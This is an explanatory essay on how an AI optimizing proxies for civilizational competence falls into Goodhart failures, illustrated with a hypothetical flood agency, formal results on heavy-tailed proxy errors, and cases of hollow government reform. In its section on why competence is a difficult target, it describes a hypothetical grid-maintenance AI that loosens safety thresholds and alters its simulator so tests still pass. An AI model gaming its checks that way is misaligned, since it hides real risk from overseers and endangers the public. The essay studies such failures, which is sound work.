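# Goodhart failures when an AI optimizes measures of civilizational competence

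## What would it mean for an AI to make a civilization more competent?

Civilizational competence is the ability of a society's people and institutions to understand problems, decide together, act on decisions and correct mistakes. A country that notices a new disease early, agrees on a response, carries it out and drops the measures that fail is more competent than one that fails at any of these steps. In 2025 and 2026, several writers on artificial intelligence proposed that advanced AI should improve this ability, arguing that much of the danger from powerful technology comes from societies that reason and coordinate badly.

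Nobody can measure a civilization's competence directly, so anyone who wants to raise it has to use proxies, such as the number of emergency plans a ministry has on file. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone makes it a target. An AI that searches hard for ways to raise a competence score could put far more pressure on a proxy than any government department has. Nobody has reported building an AI with such a goal, so the available evidence comes from formal models, small experiments, the behaviour of current AI agents and the record of governments that tried to meet indicator targets.

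### Competence, welfare and freedom of choice

The term "civilizational competence" is older than the debate about AI. In *Pohled zpět*, a look back at the revolutions of 1989, the sociologist Sztompka (1996) distinguished change in institutions and organisations from change in culture and civilization. Post-communist countries could copy Western political and economic institutions quickly, but to work inside them people needed new cultural resources, which he called "civilisational competence". In his earlier article *Civilizational Incompetence*, he had blamed the slow transition on deficiencies in entrepreneurial and civic culture, among other things. The term has a narrower use in the AI literature. Longterm Wiki's *Civilizational Competence* applies it to humanity's collective ability to get through the transition to advanced AI, and lists its parameters as governance, epistemics (how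 well a society finds out what is true), resilience and adaptability.

Sztompka's gap between having an institution and being able to run it also appears in the idea of institutional capacity, which is what an organization can carry out, as opposed to what its laws, plans or reports say. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 references on national control over AI, Tran (2026) calls the step from possession to use the conversion problem. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. A state may have full jurisdiction over a public service but no practical way to leave its cloud provider without interrupting that service. Tran proposes five conditions under which a society can learn: it recognizes and retains knowledge, passes it between institutions, protects people who raise a serious challenge, gives some body the authority to order a correction,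 and keeps a workable alternative available. The last three concern correcting mistakes, the part of competence that an inventory of assets is least likely to show.

Competence is different from welfare. A small state with oil revenue can keep its citizens healthy and rich even if its ministries cannot plan a road, and a poor country can run an excellent vaccination campaign. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes what a society needs in order to steer itself towards a good end state, without trying to identify the ideal one. These needs include material abundance, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and decision processes in which better arguments win over time. Only the last two are part of competence as defined here.

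Competence also does not guarantee good ends. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that rules that improve the collective performance of a population of AI agents do not ensure that the performance serves desirable purposes. Similarly, a police state's efficiency in carrying out its decisions does not make those decisions good. Tran keeps capacity and legitimacy separate for a similar reason, since an index that let one compensate for the other would hide the difference.

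Individual freedom of choice is easier to confuse with competence, because AI researchers have a well-developed measure of it. This measure, called empowerment, is roughly how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds to help one simulated user and measured the effect on a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, compared with a reference assistant. Their everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until the rest of the team cannot arrange its own work. The simulated people followed fixed policies and never adapted, so the percentages are weak evidence about real offices. The experiments do show that an assistant can widen one person's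 choices by narrowing another's. Even an assistant that widened everyone's choices might not make a group better at deciding things together.

### Why a group can lack abilities that its members have

Experiments with AI agents are useful here because a researcher can rearrange the group and keep the members the same. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user, the coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, the users were patients calling a fully booked clinic, and an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by displacing a routine appointment, which it then had to rebook. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 percent of cases and the coordinator in 85 percent. Lack of information explains little of the gap. Among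 the urgent patients that the teams failed to book, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80 percent of cases, and in 57 percent the agent handling the patient had them all when it took its last action.

A second test gave researchers' agents a shared overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82 to 25 percent. Paliskara and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities.

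Procedural instructions repaired much of the damage. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic not to send urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. This comparison slightly favors the teams, because the coordinator ran without the extra instructions, and the instructions also changed how each agent behaved on its own.

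*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the competence of a group from that of its members more cleanly. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and had to spread themselves over the available jobs. In one condition, all nine members of a group also saw the same number; in another, each member saw a different one. The full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, and only the assignment of numbers to groups differed. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 of eight jobs with a common number and 7.25 with different ones. Total requests for the popular option barely changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216. The individual agents were no more capable, but the groups did much better because their members spread their choices more effectively across the jobs. This did not work for agents running on another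 model, Haiku, which chose the popular option in every condition.

These results come from software agents on small tasks, so we can't infer from them how a ministry behaves. They do show that a group's ability can depend on how it is arranged as well as on its members. In all four environments that Paliskara and colleagues built, the single coordinator beat the team that had only a message channel. Someone who looked only at outcomes might be tempted to conclude that a group should fix its failures by letting one agent decide for it.

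### Who proposes it, and in what form

That shortcut appears in a footnote to *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (Douglas, 2025), a LessWrong post that is one of the main statements of the aim. Douglas argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if humanity destroys itself, the cause will be failures of collective action, institutional steering and general reasoning. A society with enough skill in these areas could therefore remove most of the risk it poses to itself. Douglas adds that as AI grows more dangerous, it will also make large gains in these skills possible. He concludes that a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination might deserve even higher priority than technical AI alignment, since it could let humanity put off the alignment problem for as long as necessary.

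In the footnote, Douglas concedes that the easy way to make a civilization coherent enough not to destroy itself is control by a dictatorship or a misaligned AI, and that keeping it "anchored to the good" is harder. A dictatorship would therefore score highly on a measure of coherence alone. Douglas also expects that governments would need to become much stronger in some respects, with stronger democratic oversight.

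One reader of the post asked why the result would not be a few well-coordinated factions, each an echo chamber and each wrong about something important. Another said that the internet, described to someone in 1980, would have sounded more helpful for coordination than language models, but that in practice it made things both better and worse. Douglas replied that he expects current models to have the same mixed effect by default, but thinks deliberate work could improve the balance.

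The fullest catalogue of what such work might produce is Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It groups its proposed technologies into five clusters:

- tools for collective epistemics, which trace where a claim came from or show how reliable its author has been;
- "angels-on-the-shoulder", personal aids that brief people before a decision or warn them of one they may regret;
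- tools for strategic awareness, such as forecasts on request and scenario planning;
- coordination tech, which helps groups find points of agreement or negotiates bargains on the parties' behalf;
- assurance and privacy tech, which can verify that a party keeps an agreement without exposing its secrets.

Qureshi, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, supports the same programme more cautiously and would like a few hundred more people to work on it. To the objection that better forecasting and negotiation also help people with harmful aims, and could even help them seize power, Qureshi replies that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding and failed cooperation, and that wide access would stop one group from pulling ahead. Qureshi presents the first claim, which is about human motives, as a guess. *Positive Alignment*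 (2026) gives the general principle that AI should be part of institutions in a way that strengthens democratic capacity and does not replace it.

In a more radical version, the AI itself has this aim. A superintelligent system should measure its success by how well others can govern themselves and treat their dependence on it as failure. It would look for the conditions that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage a shared resource well, including clear boundaries, real participation in rule-making, monitoring and graduated penalties. The AI would withdraw once enough communities and institutions could keep the wider system stable without central coordination. It would assess institutions rather than personal virtue, partly because a test of virtue would be easily corrupted once people knew about it. The proposal leaves open how the AI would distinguish a community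 that meets Ostrom's conditions from one that meets them only on paper.

Most of the other proposals concern tools that people use. A minister asks a forecasting system how likely a drought is, then decides what to do. The system's builders may have trained it for accuracy, but it does not search for ways to make the country more competent. An AI that pursues a competence score does search for them, making plans and taking whatever permitted actions raise the score. The officials who would have used a tool become part of what the AI acts on. People can ignore a tool's bad answer more easily than they can notice that an agent has spent a year improving the wrong thing.

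The border between the two is not sharp. Forethought's list includes recommender systems that optimise for users' long-term endorsement, which is already a target that someone has to measure. On its podcast, Forethought describes how individual tools could become background infrastructure, with fewer people reading each answer and deciding. In the same conversation, the speakers ask whether coordination tech is more likely to bring cooperation or collusion. In the LessWrong discussion *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, one contributor argues against treating personal agents as the natural form at all, and would put more effort into technology for interactions between people.

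### The nearest formal objective

None of these writers gives a formula for competence. The closest existing formula concerns human power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive an objective for an AI that deals with many people and does not know what any of them wants. They start with one person and one goal and aggregate from there.

A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world that person $h$ would count as success. The person's capability to attain it from the present state $s$ equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise it is

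$$C_h^{g}(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen, and $\gamma_h$ is a number below 1 that discounts delay. In words, $C$ is the chance that the person gets there, marked down for waiting. The average assumes the AI's own policy is in place, so work that the AI does for people counts towards their capability.

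One person's power adds up capability over all the goals that the person might have:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The unit is the bit. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit, and someone with four such outcomes has 2. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options worth more than gambles. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2, in which case a person who faces two outcomes decided by a coin toss has minus 1 bit.

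Power over the whole population is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

with $\xi$ a positive number that sets how much inequality counts. At $\xi=1$, two people with 1 bit each give $P=0$. Move one bit from the first to the second, and $P$ drops to about minus 0.32 although the total is the same. At $\xi=3$, no gain to seven other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person's last bit away.

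The last step covers time and uncertainty:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Here $\gamma_r$ discounts later periods, a larger $\eta$ gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a larger $\rho$ makes the AI more averse to uncertain futures. The more long-term power $L$ an action leads to, the more likely the AI is to choose it. The AI does not always choose the action with the highest value because, as Heitzig and Potham say, their metrics will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. The paper is theoretical, analysing toy situations and leaving tests with people to later research.

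One of their axioms, individualism, lets $P$ depend only on the individual powers $I_h$. A small example shows what this leaves out. Ten districts lie along a river, each in charge of one flood gate, and the valley stays dry only if all ten gates shut. Each district head might want either to keep the water out or to let it through for irrigation. At first the districts have no procedure for shutting the gates together and never manage it in time. A head who wants the water through can always get it by opening one gate, so capability is 1 for that goal and 0 for the other, and the head's power is 0 bits.

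Suppose the districts now adopt a perfect procedure, so that whenever all ten want a dry valley, they get one. Under the axioms, the AI must compute each person's capability by averaging everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. If the two goals are equally likely, the chance that the nine other district heads all want the water kept out is 1 in 512. With $\zeta=2$ and no discount for delay, each head gains between five and six millionths of a bit. The objective therefore barely changes, even though the districts have gained the one ability they need in a flood.

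It does change, so coordination still has some value to the AI under the axiom. With two districts instead of ten, the same reform would add about 0.32 bits to each head's power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2025) list better human coordination among the things they want the AI to encourage. The later paper offers the intuition that such an AI would improve collective decisions. But the AI is rewarded for coordination only through what each individual can expect to attain, and in this example that reward shrinks quickly as the group grows.

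In a single sentence in a footnote to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest defining the power of any group by its capability to attain collective goals, and basing $P$ on the powers of all groups. The ten districts, counted as one group with the two joint goals, would then go from 0 bits to 1. This measure is much closer to competence, but it would also create more work and more disputes, since even ten people form 1,023 possible groups. For a whole country, someone would have to choose which groups and which shared goals count, and the paper's axioms don't settle that choice.

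### What existing indicators count

An AI with a competence goal would probably start from numbers that governments and international bodies already publish. Many capacity indicators count laws and procedures, such as whether a country has a disaster act, an independent audit office or a published strategy. A clerk can check these easily, and they record what an institution has adopted. Other indices ask lawyers, business people or academics to rate how well officials do their work. Raters can notice failings that no statute reveals, but they are also influenced by reputation and by each other. Measures of digital government count online services, such as permit applications, and may reveal little about how well the office behind the website works. Results such as deaths in floods, days until the power returns and the share of children vaccinated are the closest measures of capacity, but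 they arrive late and depend on wealth and weather as well as skill.

Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for the United States, China and France. The indicators showed differences in the countries' resources and trends, but they largely did not measure whether correction works or whether there is a feasible way out of a technological commitment. An AI that relied on such indicators would have plenty of data on institutions' resources but very little on their ability to change course.

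The river with ten districts can serve as a hypothetical running example. Suppose a national flood agency covers all ten, and its directors tell an AI to raise the agency's readiness score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to three parts: the share of required emergency plans that the districts have filed, the speed of response in drills and minor floods, and the share of district heads who say in a yearly survey that they agree with the agency's plan. The AI can draft documents, advise staff, schedule drills, write to the districts and, with permission, run the dispatch system. The directors want an agency that can read a forecast, settle who shuts which gate, get people out in time and learn from what went wrong. They chose the three parts because they can measure them every year, whereas a flood large enough to test the agency comes perhaps once in a generation.

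## Why does a measure of competence fail when an AI optimizes it?

Before the AI arrived, the flood agency's readiness score was probably a fair guide to its capacity. Well-run districts filed more plans, moved faster in drills and quarrelled less with headquarters, so a district with a high score could usually shut its gate in time. That link formed while nobody was trying very hard to raise the score. An AI ordered to raise it applies more optimization pressure, which is the amount of search and effort that goes into raising a proxy. The link can then break even if the directors chose their measures sensibly.

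### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by cause. The mildest, which they call regressional, comes from noise. Any inexact measure mixes capacity with luck, so picking the highest score also favors good luck. Suppose the AI tries many crew rosters and keeps the one with the fastest drill times. That roster is probably good, but it probably also had dry roads on drill days, so its next times will probably be slower. It is still the best choice, but its score overstates its advantage. If the standard deviation of luck is half that of the real differences between rosters, and both follow a bell curve, a roster that scores 10 points above average is on average only 8 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this gap.

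Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a measure to values outside the range in which people observed it. To get the fastest possible response, the AI moves every crew and pump to one depot beside the river. Response times in drills and minor floods are shorter than ever, but in a large flood the depot floods first. Response speed was a good guide to competence under the arrangements the agency had tried before, but the agency had never kept all its crews and pumps in one depot by the river.

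Causal failure comes from changing a measure directly without changing what used to produce it. Officials once produced a written plan by arguing for weeks about who shuts which gate. The AI can write and file a plan for every district in an afternoon. The share of districts with a plan on file then rises to 100 percent, but no official has learned anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades. They also describe a milder version, in which a teacher drills general test-taking skills. Marks on two different tests may then rise, but marks on one become less useful for predicting marks on the other.

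Adversarial failure requires other people with their own goals. For example, district heads notice that new pumps go first to districts that agree with the agency's plan, so they tick "agree" without reading it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. When an incentive causes the problem, they call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

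The categories overlap. The AI's afternoon of filing is a causal failure if the AI is simply the directors' instrument, but an adversarial one if it counts as an agent pursuing a goal they gave it. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control, which hardly describes a lucky roster. The distinction matters to the agency because regressional failure leads to some disappointment, while the other kinds can lead to the loss of the valley.

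Another post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, treats regressional and extremal failures as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That seems right for the depot, since any engineer with a map could veto it if shown the plan before the flood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that none of the four mechanisms makes every proxy harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so a proxy needs to be tested under the optimization pressure it will face. The agency's old records cannot provide that test because they come from years without that pressure.

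### The score as capacity plus a discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi .$$

For the flood agency, $G$ is the real capacity it would have if run in a given way, $M$ is its readiness score, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, which covers everything that moves the score without moving capacity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimization pressure as selectivity. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by score and look at the average capacity of those that remain. A smaller $\alpha$ means greater pressure.

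The outcome depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. Human height has a thin tail, since no adult is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a thick one, since some people own many thousands of times the average. When the sum of two independent thick-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. So if the discrepancy has a thick tail and capacity has a thin one, the very highest scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy.

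Assuming that capacity and discrepancy are independent, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that harder selection raises the average capacity of the selected options without bound if the discrepancy is thin-tailed and capacity has no upper limit. They also proved that if the discrepancy is sufficiently thick-tailed, that average falls back to the average of all options under harder selection.

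On the way there, selection can do active harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal with an upper limit and a discrepancy that follows a power law, a standard thick-tailed distribution. Average capacity first rises with selection and then drops sharply. To see why, set the cut-off score $m$ well above anything that capacity alone could reach. An option with capacity $g$ passes only if its discrepancy is at least $m-g$. Under a power law with exponent $\beta$, a discrepancy that clears a bar tends to clear it by an amount proportional to the height of the bar. The average score of the options that pass is therefore

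$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2},$$

which is higher when $g$ is lower. Weak options need a bigger discrepancy to pass, and those that do pass overshoot by more. Among the finalists, then, a higher score tends to mean a worse option.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If score and capacity have a correlation of $\rho$, choosing a fraction of the options smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive when the discrepancy between score and capacity has a thick tail. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 percent, or the best of seven. Picking the best one in a hundred requires a correlation of 0.99995. When capacity and discrepancy both follow bell curves, the corresponding formula permits much stronger selection. At 0.99, it allows choosing the best of nearly 50 billion options. At that correlation,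 an AI that compares ten thousand plans would be well within the limit for bell curves but far beyond the limit for a thick tail, and the directors would see the same 0.99 in both cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four possible outcomes by what happens to the goal:

| Outcome | Real capacity as selection gets harder | A condition that leads to it |
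|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Capacity has a thick tail, and an independent discrepancy has a thin one |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the score and capacity become uncorrelated among the top options | Both follow bell curves, and capacity varies more than the discrepancy |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Capacity has a thin tail, and an independent discrepancy has a thick one |
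| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The discrepancy has a thick tail and is largest where capacity is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which the correlation among the top options turns negative.

As the last row of the table indicates, the outcome depends on how capacity and discrepancy are related, as well as on the tail. Independence is a poor assumption for institutions, since a district that neglects its gate has more staff hours left for drills, and the same neglect that lowers its capacity inflates its score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of capacity, but its tail gets thicker as capacity gets worse. Selecting on the score then drives average capacity down without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where a large discrepancy tends to accompany a low value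 of the goal, that value falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner. Someone who knew only how thick the tail was could therefore misjudge the danger. For bell curves, dependence changed the size of the gains, but the outcome remained benign.

Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence about tails in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. One model's grades for 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests thin-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality. These results don't carry over to a score built from plans, drills and surveys. The directors would have to observe real capacity before they could measure the tail of that score's discrepancy from it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write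 down the true goal of a general-purpose AI, so nobody can know in advance which case applies or where the breaking point lies. They also call the strong case a plausible default, which is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

### What the score leaves out

A score can also fail without any randomness, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values, and gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of them. The person always prefers more of any attribute, but increasing one uses up limited resources. Once those run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

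They first prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute the score omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the score includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing. The readiness score omits the upkeep of the gates, the goodwill between neighbouring districts and the hours that staff spend reviewing what went wrong last time. An AI with a limited budget that fully maximized the score would reduce all of these to their minimum.

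Their main theorem shows that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. The theorem assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or undesirable. Diminishing returns guarantee this if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, and if marginal costs never shrink to nothing. The conclusion no longer holds if the robot can keep the omitted attributes fixed, or if people keep revising the proxy as conditions change.

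Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends heavily on how low the neglected goods can fall. In one example, two goods count equally, neither can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only one of them. Maximizing the proxy always ends at a total utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each good but a gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth also objects that an assumption made by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rules out any utility function with a minimum, although proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

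Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The flood agency's directors could check it without formulas by asking whether any drill time or filing rate would make up for ten gates rusted open. If the answer is no, their score meets the condition. Like the original theorems, Neth's result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm arrives.

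The directors could respond by adding gate upkeep to the score, and then the next thing they find missing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that a very capable agent can safely maximize a fixed, outcome-based objective only if the objective contains at least a certain amount of information about what its designers want. Roughly, that minimum is the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest a minimum of millions or billions of terabytes.

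The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. People's values are more regular than either version assumes, which should lower the requirement. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to remain prohibitive but leave a fuller analysis to later work.

### A worked example: crews and paperwork

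A small example shows how a score that works well on a small budget can fail on a larger one. The AI divides the agency's budget between training crews, on which it spends $x$, and paperwork, on which it spends $y$. Let

$$\text{score}=2\sqrt{x}+y,\qquad \text{real capacity}=2\sqrt{x}-0.2\,y .$$

Training has diminishing returns, so a crew learns more from its first exercise than from its fiftieth. Paperwork raises the score at a steady rate but reduces capacity, because it takes up the crews' time. The functions are illustrative, and they assign zero capacity to an agency that spends nothing.

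An extra unit of money adds $1/\sqrt{x}$ to the score if it goes to training, where $x$ is the amount already spent on training, and 1 if it goes to paperwork. Training adds more until $x=1$, so the AI spends the first unit on training and everything after that on paperwork, however large the budget.

| Budget | Training | Paperwork | Score | Real capacity | Capacity if all the money went to training |
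|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 6.6 |

Up to a budget of 1, the agency's score equals its capacity, so a careful evaluator who tested the score only on small budgets would find a perfect correlation and approve it. At a budget of 11, the score is six times as high as at a budget of 1, but the agency is no more capable than one with no money.

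If AI then makes paperwork four times as productive, the score becomes $2\sqrt{x}+4y$, while each unit of money spent on paperwork still takes as much of the crews' time as before. Training is the better buy only while $1/\sqrt{x}$ is above 4, so the AI stops training at $x=1/16$. Capacity peaks at 0.5, a quarter of its earlier peak, and falls to zero at a budget of about 2.6 instead of 11. With a budget of 5, the score is above 20 and capacity is below zero. This happens without anyone lying or the AI making an error in pursuing its goal, because the agency got a better tool for the part of its work that matters less. Language models have made documents cheap to produce, but they have probably done much less to lower the cost of having a crew practise on a real gate.

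The outcome depends on the shape of the functions. If paperwork also had diminishing returns, with a score of $2\sqrt{x}+2\sqrt{y}$, the AI would split the money evenly, and capacity would keep rising until the budget reached 50. A cap on the credit for paperwork would also help. Once every required plan was on file, more filing would add nothing to the score, so the AI would spend the remaining money on the crews, at least until someone persuaded the directors to require more plans.

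### Why competence is a difficult target

Many proxies get corrected because the outcome they stand for is soon observed. A shop that mistakes website visits for sales finds out at the end of the month. Competence can't be observed directly, and a large part of it shows only in a crisis. A major flood may come only once in a generation, and it gives an agency with ten districts just ten observations, all from the same storm. Those might be enough to roughly estimate the correlation between the measure and competence, but they reveal almost nothing about the rare cases where the two differ most.

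Some ways of raising a competence score also make a crisis worse. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score looks excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An AI could similarly raise a flood agency's score by cutting spare pumps and idle crews, which look like waste in every year without a flood. It might go decades without any sign of trouble.

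The people whose competence is being measured also do the measuring. District heads fill in the yearly survey, staff grade the drills, and directors decide whether the score is still meaningful. The AI advises or writes to all of them. Similarly, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that safety tests for AI models cannot serve as an outside check because they belong to the same system of incentives as the models. The district heads' ratings would rise if the agency responded better to floods, but they would also rise if the heads came to expect less of a good response, and the survey cannot show which of these happened.

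El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version of this problem. An algorithm recommends content to a user, who replies that it should have been higher or lower on some scale. The user's taste drifts towards what the algorithm has already shown. The designers use a test that underestimates this drift to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm. Across versions, the test score and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 in real satisfaction, while the best available version would have scored 56,539 in real satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling.

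Those algorithms followed a fixed rule, with no intent to manipulate anyone. The harm came from a test that underestimated how much people adapt. An AI that worked with an agency's staff every day for years would also change their habits and standards, whether or not it planned to. If it made them worse at noticing mistakes, they would also be less likely to notice that decline.

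## How can institutions score well without being able to do the work?

Suppose the flood agency's AI has filed a plan for each of the ten districts, and every plan names a crew, a gate and a time limit. An inspector from the finance ministry could read all ten and find nothing wrong, yet not learn whether anyone in the third district can still turn the wheel on its gate. Hollow compliance means meeting the formal requirements of a measure without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Governments practised it long before AI, and their record shows in some detail how an institution's score stops reflecting its capacity.

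### Copying the look of a working state

Many poor countries have spent decades reforming their governments but gained very little ability to carry out policies. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) attributes this partly to isomorphic mimicry, a concept from the sociology of organizations. In isomorphic mimicry, a weak institution adopts the structures, laws and procedures of successful ones without gaining their ability to do the work.

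An organization needs legitimacy to keep its budget. It can earn legitimacy by showing results or by adopting the same structure as respected organizations elsewhere. Results take years and may never come, while a foreign organization chart can be copied in a few months and already has the approval of international experts as best practice. Donors often reward the copy because they also have to show progress, and they can count training sessions held and reforms adopted at the end of the year. If funders can't tell a real improvement from a copied form, officials gain nothing by taking the risk of experimenting, so it makes sense even for honest officials to follow the rules.

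After its civil war, Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern information system that moved money more efficiently than before. On the donors' standard assessment, its financial management scored higher than that of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But the assessment covers both the form of laws and procedures and what officials do with them, and Mozambique averaged a B on form and a C on practice. Its budget documents were exemplary, but outsiders could see little of how ministries spent the money. Officials in those ministries said that nobody had asked them what system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have. The reform brought some improvement, but less than the country's ranking suggested, and a single average grade would have hidden the gap between form and practice.

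Rural schools in India improved in form, but teacher attendance did not. Researchers who visited schools in several states in 1996 found 48 percent of the teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose and many schools looked better, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 percent.

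Mimicry does more damage when someone mistakes the copy for a working institution and gives it real work. Pritchett and colleagues use the term premature load bearing for giving a new or weak organization tasks that are too complex for it, too early and too often. They argue that such demands undercut local learning, the legitimacy of the reform and the support of the political groups it depends on. For example, a district office might have four staff who reliably inspect one flood gate a month. A new law, copied from a rich country, requires a monthly written report on every gate, pump and embankment. The staff can't do this, and they get no credit for the part they can do, so they fill in the reports at their desks. The reports take up the time they used for the one real inspection, so that stops too. The office is now less capable than it was before the reform, and its staff have learned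 that they only need to comply on paper.

The usual reactions to such a failure make little difference. A better policy doesn't help if it requires just as much work from the office, and training doesn't help if the workload is still far beyond the staff. Spending more on the same design also does little, though it looks reasonable because the design works in Denmark.

Pritchett and colleagues divided each country's gain in capability since independence by the number of years, then extended that pace into the future. On a scale from 1 for Somalia to 10 for Singapore, Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years, a gain of 0.025 a year. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest countries, the average across three indicators was 672 years. These numbers are not forecasts. Haiti would need 583 years by one indicator and 4,080 by another, and all the indicators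 rest on subjective ratings. Still, they make it hard to argue that decades of reform had succeeded unnoticed.

### Doing Business, an index that became a target

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows what happens when governments aim at a published number. According to *The demise of Doing Business* (Beck 2021), the index began as a research tool, and its first separate report came out in 2004. For each country, the Bank consulted experts and legal documents to work out how much time and money the law required a firm to spend on registering, putting up a building, importing goods or paying its taxes. Several indicators used a hypothetical standard firm to make the answers comparable. Researchers liked the data because each number was tied to a particular rule that a government could change.

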